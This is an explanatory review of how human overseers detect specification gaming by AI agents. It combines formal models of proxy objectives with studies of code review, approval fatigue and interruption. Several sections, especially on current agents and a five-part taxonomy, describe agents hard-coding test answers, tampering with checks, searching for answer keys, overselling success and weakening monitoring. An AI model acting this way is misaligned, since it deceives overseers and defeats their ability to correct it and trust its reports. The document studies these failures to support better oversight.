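# How human overseers detect specification gaming by AI agents

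## Specification gaming and what an overseer can see of it

Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, is behaviour in which an AI system satisfies the literal terms of its objective without achieving what the people who set the objective wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a student copying a classmate's homework to get the right answers without learning the material. It causes most trouble for people who have to rely on an AI system's work, because a gamed result can look just like a good one. Whether they notice depends a good deal on how much of the work they can see.

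An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The overseer is the person who must judge or steer that work, such as a user, a paid rater or an expert reviewer. The intended goal is what the overseer wants done, whether or not anyone has written it down. Intended goals are hard to measure, so developers score agents on a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in such as a test result or a person's approval. An agent games its specification when it scores well on the proxy objective in a way that does not serve the intended goal. A run is one complete attempt at a task, and its trace is the readable record of messages, actions, tool outputs and sometimes the agent's reasoning.

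Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. The designers' mistake was in the reward formula, and anyone who watched the arm for a few seconds would have noticed the result. Having a person watch and judge every attempt might therefore seem to solve the problem.

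### The robot hand

The best-known counterexample comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing a way to train agents without a hand-written objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method in full. The system takes short video clips of the agent's behaviour. A person compares two clips and picks the better one, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell". A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give each moment a number so that the clips people prefer get higher totals. If two clips have predicted totals a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e^a / (e^a + e^b). Meanwhile, the agent learns by trial and error to maximise its predicted total, and the system sends the person new clips as the agent's behaviour changes.

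OpenAI wanted a simulated hand to grasp a ball, but the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only seemed to be grasping it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, points out that the raters saw the scene from a single viewpoint. From there, a hand in front of the ball looked much the same as a hand around it. The raters approved of what they saw, the reward predictor learned from their approval to reward it, and the agent had no incentive to learn the much harder task of gripping the ball.

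In the experiments Christiano and colleagues describe, clips lasted one to two seconds, contractors spent three to five seconds on an average pair, and their instructions told them to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." A careful rater could follow that instruction exactly and still approve of the hovering hand. The method allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. That assumption accounts for random mistakes, which cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, but not for a bad camera angle, which misleads every rater in the same direction.

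OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which let raters judge depth. It kept the same raters and training method.

### True value, proxy score and observation

For any run x, let R*(x) be its true value, meaning how well it serves the intended goal, and let R(x) be its proxy score. Let O(x) be the overseer's observation of the run, meaning the video, summary, test report or trace that reaches them.

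Gaming means that R rises while R* does not. As the hand learned to hover, R rose with the raters' approval, but R* did not, because the hand wasn't holding anything. A rising R is weak evidence for or against gaming, since R and R* often rise together at first. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) found that true value first rose and then fell under increasing pressure on the proxy in 19.3% of their simulated experiments.

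In run h the hand grasps the ball, and in run g it only hovers, so R*(h) is higher than R*(g). If O(h) = O(g), an overseer who relies on O cannot tell the two runs apart, however expert or patient they are. An overseer can detect gaming only if O differs between the honest run and the gamed one.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which different states of the world can produce the same observation. In one example, an agent tries to install graphics software by typing commands. The installation fails, and the agent sends the error messages to a place where the system discards them, so the user sees a log without errors. In simplified notation, the user's overestimation error is max(0, V − R*), where V is the value the user infers from the observation and R* is the true value. An optimistic user reads the clean log as success, so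 V is well above R*, and an agent that learns from this user's ratings learns to hide errors.

Background knowledge about an agent is of limited help to an overseer. Lang and colleagues note that a person who knew exactly how an agent behaves could rate it correctly without observing anything. But an overseer who knows only that such agents sometimes hide errors can distrust every log that shows no errors, yet cannot tell which one is false.

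Detection requires a difference in O, but the overseer must also look at the part that differs and understand it. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers whose accounts Dharna and colleagues gathered, worked on agents meant to command small armies in the video game StarCraft II. The reward went up, and the team took this for progress. When they looked at the agents' behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in program then took over and fought the battle for them. The trick was obvious when O was the battle, but it could not be distinguished from skilful play by the reward curve alone.

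### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when a proxy leaves room for this. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Write J(π) for the average total of R over the runs that a policy π produces, and J*(π) for the same average of R*. The proxy is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

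J(π) < J(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′).

In words, some change of behaviour raises the proxy score and lowers the true value. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic. If π cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, then J(π) = 0 and J*(π) = 2. If π′ cleans only the attic, then J(π′) = 1 and J*(π′) = 1. Switching from π to π′ therefore raises the proxy score by 1 and lowers the true value by 1. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such pair exists, because any increase in the proxy score adds at least 1 to the true value, and neglecting the kitchen can subtract at most 1.

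Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if R or R* is constant and so cannot rank policies. Nearly every proxy in use is therefore hackable, but this does not imply that any agent has found a way to exploit it.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call that standard "clearly too restrictive" and start from how designers choose proxies in practice. Designers imagine some normal behaviour, the base policy, and pick a measure that correlates with true value when agents behave that way. For example, average car speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as people drive the way they usually do. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending with lower true value (J*) than the base policy. Mediocre work that is no worse than the base policy does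 not count.

Both definitions require true value to fall, which is too strict for an overseer. Suppose the base policy is the untrained hand, which never grasped anything either. Hovering then does not reduce true value relative to the base policy, so it would not count as gaming under Laidlaw and colleagues' test. Yet the overseer now wrongly believes that the hand can grasp. The looser definition, that R rises while R* does not, includes this case and is better for questions about detection.

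### Gaming by current agents

Specification gaming extends beyond toy programs with hands and Lego blocks. In 2026, agents game ordinary professional work, much of it software. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gathers the year's findings. Some coding agents write the answers that an automated test expects directly into the program, or they attack the test. Others search for the answers. In March, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6, while taking a test called BrowseComp, sometimes worked out which test it was taking and looked online for the answer key. Two such attempts succeeded and sixteen failed. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that the same model tried to game the task in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of a test called MirrorCode. In June, METR described how OpenAI's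 GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose a task's hidden tests.

Gaming also affects people using agents for real work. Rogero reports that the research organisation Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions and found high rates of "overselling", in which the agent misreports its success to the user, and of attempts to weaken monitoring or review. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained a severe case.

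The benchmark *RH-Detect* (2026), which draws on eleven public datasets, has a taxonomy with five forms of gaming by language models:

- output style gaming, where the model pads an answer with length, formatting or keywords;
- sycophancy, where it agrees with the user whatever the facts;
- evaluation gaming, where it passes an automated check without a genuine solution;
- reward tampering, where it alters the check itself, for instance by replacing a verification function with one that always reports a pass;
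- deception, where it conceals what it did or how it got its result.

In the notation above, deception acts directly on O. Evaluation gaming and tampering often leave a finished product that looks the same as an honest success, such as a correct answer or passing tests. O is then the same for an overseer who sees only the product, because the evidence is in the code or the trace.

### Honest errors and welcome surprises

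A high R with a low R* can come from an honest error rather than gaming. For example, an agent might try to write a function that sorts lists but produce one that fails on empty lists, which the tests happen not to include. Another agent might write a function that does no sorting and only looks up the expected outputs in a stored table. Both functions pass every test. An overseer can distinguish them by changing the check while keeping the goal the same. On new lists, the faulty function still does well, while the table fails. The same method works for the hand. If the camera is moved to the side, raters will still approve of a real grasp but not of the hovering hand.

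An agent's motive is a poor guide to whether it is gaming its specification. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the dungeon game NetHack that stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points and never pursued the game's real aim. These agents gamed the score with no notion that anyone disapproved.

Some unexpected solutions are better than anything the overseer had in mind. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move (the thirty-seventh) so odd that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake, as David Silver of DeepMind recalls in Dharna and colleagues' collection. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design quantum optics experiments and gave it components that should have allowed entangled states of at most nine dimensions, but it returned a design that produced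 a ten-dimensional state. A bug or an exploit would produce just this kind of result, and an overseer with a rule against impossible results would have rejected the design. Krenn needed several days of discussion with his doctoral adviser to establish that it was sound. The program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he did not know.

The same system can make a real discovery and also game its specification. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them, made the largest improvement in 20 years to one bound for a well-known combinatorics problem. According to Alex Novikov, who worked on it, FunSearch also found where the correct answer was stored in memory for comparison, and changed that answer to make the target easier to hit.

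Krakovna and colleagues put such solutions on a spectrum from the flipped block to AlphaGo's move, but concede that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". This is partly because people want different things from the same run. A researcher testing a learning algorithm may welcome a clever loophole as a sign that the algorithm works, but someone who needs the blocks stacked will not.

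A finding that Rogero reports from Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, shows that overseers can still disagree about what counts as gaming. Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, and the auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known fix. No human reviewer confirmed this figure. A retrieved fix that works is a good result for a company that wants its bug fixed, and a sensible engineer would look for one, but it is gaming to a tester who wants to know what the model can work out alone. New tests of the code cannot settle the disagreement, because the code may well be fine. The two overseers have different intended goals, so the same run has two values of R*, and examining the trace for longer will not reconcile them.

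### Wrong approvals, missed cases and false alarms

The research literature is inconsistent in how it names the mistakes that overseers and automated detectors make. For example, it uses "false positive" for two nearly opposite mistakes: sometimes the term means that a person accepted bad work, and sometimes that a detector flagged good work.

| Error | The run | The response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
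| Wrong approval | The work is wrong, through gaming or honest error | The overseer accepts it | A rater prefers the clip of the hovering hand |
| Missed case | The run contains gaming | Nobody flags the gaming | A reviewer rejects hard-coded answers as untidy code and suspects nothing |
| False alarm | The run contains no gaming | A detector or overseer flags it | A physicist dismisses a sound ten-dimensional design as an exploit |

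A wrong approval and a missed case often occur together, as they did with the hand, but the reviewer in the table avoids a wrong approval and still misses the case. Studies of people mostly count wrong approvals of ordinary or planted errors, while studies of gaming mostly count missed cases and false alarms by automated detectors, so percentages from one kind of study cannot be substituted for those from the other.

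False alarms also make up a larger share of all alarms when gaming is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs contain gaming, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so nearly three quarters of the runs it passes to a human reader contain no gaming.

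## How people check an agent's finished work, and where the check fails

Finished work usually comes with some sign that it is good, such as a confident summary or a list of passed tests. If the work is faulty, the overseer will wrongly approve it if they fail at any of five steps: deciding to look beyond that sign, testing for the right risk, producing evidence that would expose the fault, reading that evidence correctly, and acting on it.

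In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed people through these steps as they worked with a coding agent. The researchers planted the faults, so the results concern errors rather than gaming. But they recorded what each person did with each faulty piece of code, which shows where the checking failed.

### The experiment

The main study had 36 participants aged 19 to 35, who all knew at least basic Python. Each used an agent to write six short functions, such as one that totals members' bills. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two more it had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but still passed the automatic checks. In the other two the failure was visible, as the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. Each of the two rounds had one task of each kind, in an order that varied between participants.

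Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reopen the brief that set out the requirements. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, but they could not see what those checks tested. The instructions warned them that a pass showed only that the basics worked, and that the code could still break a requirement or fail on unusual inputs. Some people relied on the checks anyway. One participant ran the test cases and the checks and, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

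Participants repaired the defect in 28 (39%) of 71 silent-defect tasks and left it in place in the other 43. A 72nd task is excluded because it has no usable outcome.

| Step reached | Tasks | What stopped the others from going further |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | 6 relied on the passing checks alone |
| Looked further | 65 | 23 made only generic checks |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 tested a risk unrelated to the defect |
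| Produced revealing evidence | 35 | 5 misread it |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 failed to repair it |
| Repaired the defect | 26 | |

Two more repairs, which bring the total to 28, came from people who looked further but did no targeted testing. According to the paper's text, both repairs came from reading and editing the code by hand, but the flow chart's caption lists a generic check as the source of one.

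Participants looked further into the agent's work in 65 tasks (92%), but in 23 of these the check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. Those 23 tasks make up more than half of the 43 failures. Participants repaired the defect in 26 of the 40 tasks where they tested a task-specific risk, but in only 2 of the 31 where they did not. Whether a check counts as generic or specific is partly a matter of judgement, though. A second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the participants' messages and test code, and agreed with the first on 75% of it.

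### Deciding to look further

The 92% figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work, because participants had one function to deliver at a time and wore smart glasses that recorded where they looked. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

Research on older kinds of automation suggests that it matters a lot whether checking is a person's only task. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. Researchers call this complacency: people stop monitoring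 automation properly because they assume it works. But when monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently whether or not the system's reliability changed. The coding study is closer to that easier condition than to a normal working day.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how scrutiny changes with experience, using 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) by 400 people who had each done at least ten. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general.

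Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of whether the agents' code improved, and all four main agents received updates during the period. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments from reviewers. The data therefore show that people scrutinised agents' work less as they gained experience with it, but not how many faults they missed as a result.

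### Choosing a test that can expose the fault

In the billing task, the function had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The planted defect made the function ignore refunds as if they were cancelled charges, so only a test that included a refund could reveal it.

| Test for one member | Correct total | Faulty total | Exposes the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
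| Approved charge of 50 | 50 | 50 | No |
| Approved charge of 50, cancelled charge of 30 | 50 | 50 | No |
| Approved charge of 50, refund of 20 | 30 | 50 | Yes |
| Approved charge of 50, refund of 50 | 0 | 50 | Yes |

A test can expose a fault only if the correct program and the faulty one give different results on it. The raters of the robot hand likewise needed a view in which grasping and hovering looked different. The test with the cancelled charge checks a real requirement from the brief, but the faulty code handles cancellations correctly, so someone could run twenty tests like it and learn nothing about refunds. The equal refund is the best test because the right answer is obviously zero, which makes a total of 50 hard to overlook.

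Participants caught the billing defect in 9 of 12 tasks. Another function merged overlapping class times in the same room, and participants caught its defect in only 1 of 12. The function should have kept back-to-back classes separate, but it merged them because it compared times with "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". It handled overlapping classes and classes with a gap between them correctly, so participants could see the defect only by trying two classes that shared a boundary, such as 9 to 10 and 10 to 11. The wrong output, a single block from 9 to 11, also looks like a reasonable timetable.

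The catch rates for the other four defects ranged from 25% to 50%. The overall rate of 39% is an average over the six defects the researchers happened to choose, and a different six could easily have produced a very different rate.

People miss the right test partly because they tend to look for counterexamples only once they are suspicious. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result. Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. At those rates, if half of all assertions are correct, an assertion a programmer accepts has only about a 59% chance of being correct. The incorrect assertions in this study were ordinary AI errors,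 not specification gaming.

Ten more programmers then talked through their reasoning on five assertions each. They judged an assertion wrong 29 times, and in 18 of those cases they worked through an example that would make it fail. In 14 of the 18, they used the example to confirm a doubt they already had. This is efficient when errors look odd, but a silent defect gives people little reason to doubt the code.

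Some participants in the coding study had the agent do this step. One copied in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well agents check their own work, with no people involved. They ran ten agents on a set of command-line tasks, recorded whether each agent's checks found an error in its first complete solution, and then scored that solution with the official test. The agents checked their work in 99.5% of runs but detected only 61% of the incorrect solutions. The solution was wrong 93% of the time when an agent's checks found an error, but right only 52% of the time when they found none. An overseer should take an agent's report of an error seriously, but a report of no errors is weak evidence that the work is correct.

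### Reading the evidence

In five of the 35 tasks where participants produced revealing evidence, they did not recognise it. An experiment from 2010 suggests how this can happen. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the students could check each diagnosis against the raw readings before accepting it. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 students followed it.

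Six of the 11 students had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened every one, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people keep up the routine of checking but stop processing what they see. A log of which files a reviewer opened would not reveal this failure.

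The coding study did not test participants' memory in this way, so it does not show whether the five were inattentive or did not know what the right output was. For example, a person who runs the billing function on a long list of charges has to work out the correct total independently to recognize that the function's total is wrong.

Participants had less trouble acting on the evidence. They recognised the defect in 30 tasks and failed to repair it in four of those.

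### Confidence, time and skill

Participants who missed a defect usually didn't realize it. After each task they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met every requirement, and in 34 of the 43 missed cases (79%) they gave a 4 or a 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had repaired the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). The programmers who judged assertions for Kaufman and colleagues were also about equally confident whether their judgements were right or wrong. A team therefore learns very little from a reviewer's assurance that the code is fine.

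Time was a better guide to whether participants caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of this gap is the time it took to fix the defect after finding it. But the programmers in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues had nothing to fix, and they too took longer to reject an incorrect assertion (123 seconds on average) than to accept one by mistake (97 seconds). In the coding study, people who repaired the defect also went without typing for 62% of the task, compared with 43% for those who did not, and may have been reading the code or thinking about it during that time. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed.

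Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. However, they gave these ratings after finishing the task, and finding a bug could well have made them feel more thorough.

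Programming skill seemed to help. The six beginners repaired 17% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Kaufman and colleagues had a larger sample and found no evidence that programming experience or Python expertise predicted accuracy. Perhaps skill matters more when people can build and run their own tests, as they could in the coding study, than when they judge a line of code in a survey. But the coding study had so few beginners and advanced programmers that its trend could also be partly chance.

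Expertise does not seem to stop people from neglecting to check. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

Participants repaired 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They looked further about as often as before (91% of tasks, against 92%), but they tested a relevant risk more often (63%, against 50%) and were much better at understanding what they found. Four of the five cases of misread evidence came from the first round. After the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks, only the gains in recognising and repairing defects were statistically clear.

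Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. One participant had felt sure of all three but, after learning that one had failed, began to suspect "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Such feedback is rare in normal work, where a silent defect may not surface for months, if ever. Practice with the interface may also have helped. Average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

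### After a visible failure

Several of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they started paying attention again when something went obviously wrong. One remembered an AI system citing an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it." The researchers therefore expected participants to check more carefully after a visible failure.

Overall, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before the visible failure in a round (39%) as after it (40%). This comparison is imperfect because every participant had already encountered a visible failure by the second round.

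Participants caught the silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after the visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This would fit an effect that wears off after a single success, but the 11 tasks came from just six people. The published counts also disagree by one task, since 12 and 1 make 13 of 35, or 37%, not the reported 40%. That one task matters because if participants had caught two of the 11 defects instead of one, a standard exact test on the task counts would give a p-value of about 0.14, and the difference would no longer be significant.

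Reichenbach and colleagues found a much longer-lasting effect. Students who saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start opened 97.4% of the readings they needed over the next two hours, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no failure. The first group's trust in the aid slowly recovered, but their checking did not decline. When the aid failed at the end of a session, 2 of the 44 students who had seen an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

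The kind of failure may explain the different results. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes a 2008 experiment on the same simulator. During training, some students experienced alarms failing to sound, while the others were only warned that failures could happen. When an alarm later failed to sound, 18% of the first group missed the fault, compared with 80% of the second. But the experience did not make students more careful about the aid's diagnoses. About three quarters of all participants accepted a wrong one, with almost no difference between the groups.

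People learned to distrust the part that had failed. Reichenbach's students met the same type of failure twice and had trained for hours on which readings would expose it. In the coding study, a visible failure was something like a function that returned nothing, and the checks flagged it. That may have taught participants to watch for failing checks, which doesn't help them find a defect that passes. Similarly, an overseer who has caught an agent storing test answers in its code might look for stored answers next time and miss that the agent has altered a test.

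### From planted defects to gaming

The defects planted in the coding study resemble gaming because the visible checks pass, although no agent in the study gamed its task. An ordinary bug gets past the checks by luck, while an agent under pressure to pass them will tend to leave its faults in places they don't cover. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build whole software systems, relies on this difference and measures gaming by comparing results on visible and held-out tests. A person who stops at a passing result will accept both ordinary bugs and gamed code. Rerunning the supplied example does not help, since gamed code will usually pass that too.

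The 39% catch rate does not carry over to crude gaming, which should be easier to catch than these defects were. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), agents can hard-code the answers to test cases or edit the test files. Someone who found a table of stored totals in the billing function could see the problem without thinking of refunds. A few tests on fresh data would also expose the table, as with the stored table of sorted lists, but they could easily miss the planted defect, which gave wrong answers only when there was a refund.

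Other features of real work make gaming harder to catch. Participants in the coding study could trust the output when they ran the code themselves, but an overseer can't rely on test results if the agent has edited the tests. Participants also had a written brief to compare the code with, but in real work much of the intended goal is often unwritten. And they checked only a single short function, while the systems in *SpecBench* run from 1,500 to 110,000 lines, far too much for most overseers to read closely.

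People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Participants in the study had good reason to expect trouble, because a third of the tasks had a silent defect and another third failed visibly. By comparison, just under 2% of the real coding transcripts in Rogero's survey contained a severe case of overselling or weakening oversight. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those images, even though they knew the proportion in advance. Sorting cells is very different from reviewing code, so the 51% figure does not transfer, but the same tendency would lower catch rates for rare gaming.

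Adding more reviewers does not necessarily solve this. In the same experiment, majority votes of seven people missed even more of the rare cells than individuals did, because voting increases errors when each voter is wrong more than half the time. Eleven of the 12 people who received the faulty timetable function failed to fix it, so a majority vote would almost certainly have approved it. A team would catch more by investigating anything that even one reviewer flags, though it would also raise more false alarms.

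Finally, the study counted repaired defects, but an overseer can repair gamed code without noticing the gaming, like the reviewer who mistook hard-coded answers for untidy code. An overseer who doesn't notice the gaming has little reason to recheck the agent's other work.

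## Noticing gaming while the agent is still working

By the time an agent finishes, it may have spent hours building on a gamed result or merged it into code that other people use. An overseer who steps in earlier can limit the damage. They may also see things that aren't visible in the finished product, such as an edit to a test file.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom used coding agents daily. They describe four forms of oversight work, each of which gives overseers a different chance to counter gaming.

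| Form of oversight | What developers did | Use against gaming |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Wrote standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions | Blocks tricks that the overseer has thought of |
| Co-planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces | Spells out more of the intended goal, though the agent may depart from the plan |
| Real-time monitoring | Followed the agent's actions and reasoning, and stopped it if necessary | Can show the gaming itself |
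| Post hoc review | Read the changed code and ran tests | Depends on what the finished work reveals |

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning during a run, and those who looked at it skimmed. They noticed trouble through rough cues, such as a run that took unusually long. A long run time may help them spot a stuck agent, but an agent that stores the expected answers instead of working them out could well finish early.

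Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers watched so little because they gave the agents small, quick tasks. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. People who leave an agent running for hours may supervise it differently.

### The formal case for checking during the work

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives a mathematical argument for intervening while the agent is still working. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility U increases with each one. Resources are limited (C ≤ 0), so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives an agent a proxy objective that counts only some of the attributes, and the agent maximizes that proxy within the constraint.

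Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. With some illustrative starting values, and no attribute allowed below zero, the system might go through these states:

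| State | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy score rises throughout, but the true value rises by 2 and then falls by about 6. The floor of zero limits the loss in this example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if a world pushed too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, and if the attributes missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

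They then let the person check the agent at regular intervals. At each check, the person sees how every attribute has changed so far and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. This does not help by itself, because an agent could ruin diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check. The only safe choice is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

The paper therefore adds the assumption that the agent is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices uncounted attributes only as far as it needs to for gains on the proxy. The person also has to choose the proxy well. The sensitivity of attribute i is

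(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the attribute's current value. It measures how much utility the person gains by spending a little more of the limited resources on that attribute. In the example it equals 1/(2sᵢ), which at the start is 1/6 for revenue and engagement quality and 1/12 for diversity and well-being. If the proxy counts the most sensitive attributes, any small enough gain on the proxy also raises the true value. Revenue and engagement quality are therefore the right things to count at the start. At the midway point all four sensitivities are 1/10, and beyond it the person should change the proxy or stop.

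The timing of the checks matters because the guarantee holds only near the current state. An agent that moves at a speed of at most ε travels at most εδ between checks that are δ apart, so εδ has to be small enough to keep the agent within the safe region. Suppose the recommendation system takes three hours to reach the midway point and eleven to reach the highest proxy score. An overseer who checks every hour can stop it while the true value is close to its peak, but if the first check comes after eleven hours, the true value will already be lower than it was at the start.

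The person in this model sees the true state of every attribute at every check. Real overseers see only observations, and gaming often works by making those observations look better than the true state. Frequent checks did not help the people who rated the robot hand, because every clip came from the same misleading camera angle.

In the model, checks also use no resources, and the person's judgement is as good at the hundredth check as at the first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the limits of human rationality to future work. They note that the agent must not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.

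### How often people approve and interrupt

Coding agents show how people behave when they can check an agent's work often. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users to approve each command or file change. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

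A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention because most requests are harmless. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user approves 99% of requests and a user who never reads them approves 100%. A test of vigilance needs to include requests that a careful person would certainly refuse.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more requests. More frequent checks can therefore make each check less effective, which the formal model leaves out.

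Anthropic published these numbers to argue for replacing manual approval with its own automated check. The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual, but they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. The test used planted dangers, and gaming would probably be harder to spot than these from an approval request, because a command that runs the test suite looks the same whether or not the agent has weakened the tests.

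People scrutinise plans much more than single actions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, but 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. Some users probably rejected a plan because they had changed their minds, rather than because it was faulty.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in almost 18,000 coding sessions that developers had chosen to share. In 14.7% of the cases where a user interrupted the agent, its last step had been to leave planning mode, which accounts for only 0.1% of all tool calls. This is a good moment to correct a misunderstanding, but it is often too early to catch gaming, because an agent may game a test only after it has tried to pass it honestly and failed.

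Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns and objected to its output in 45.7%, while the agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3%. Some objections came from users who had changed their requirements. An AI model did the labelling, and it matched human labels 79% of the time when distinguishing objections from other messages. The figures therefore show that users were active, but they don't measure how many faults users found. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, which leaves little time to follow the agent's actions, and most objections came after the turn had ended.

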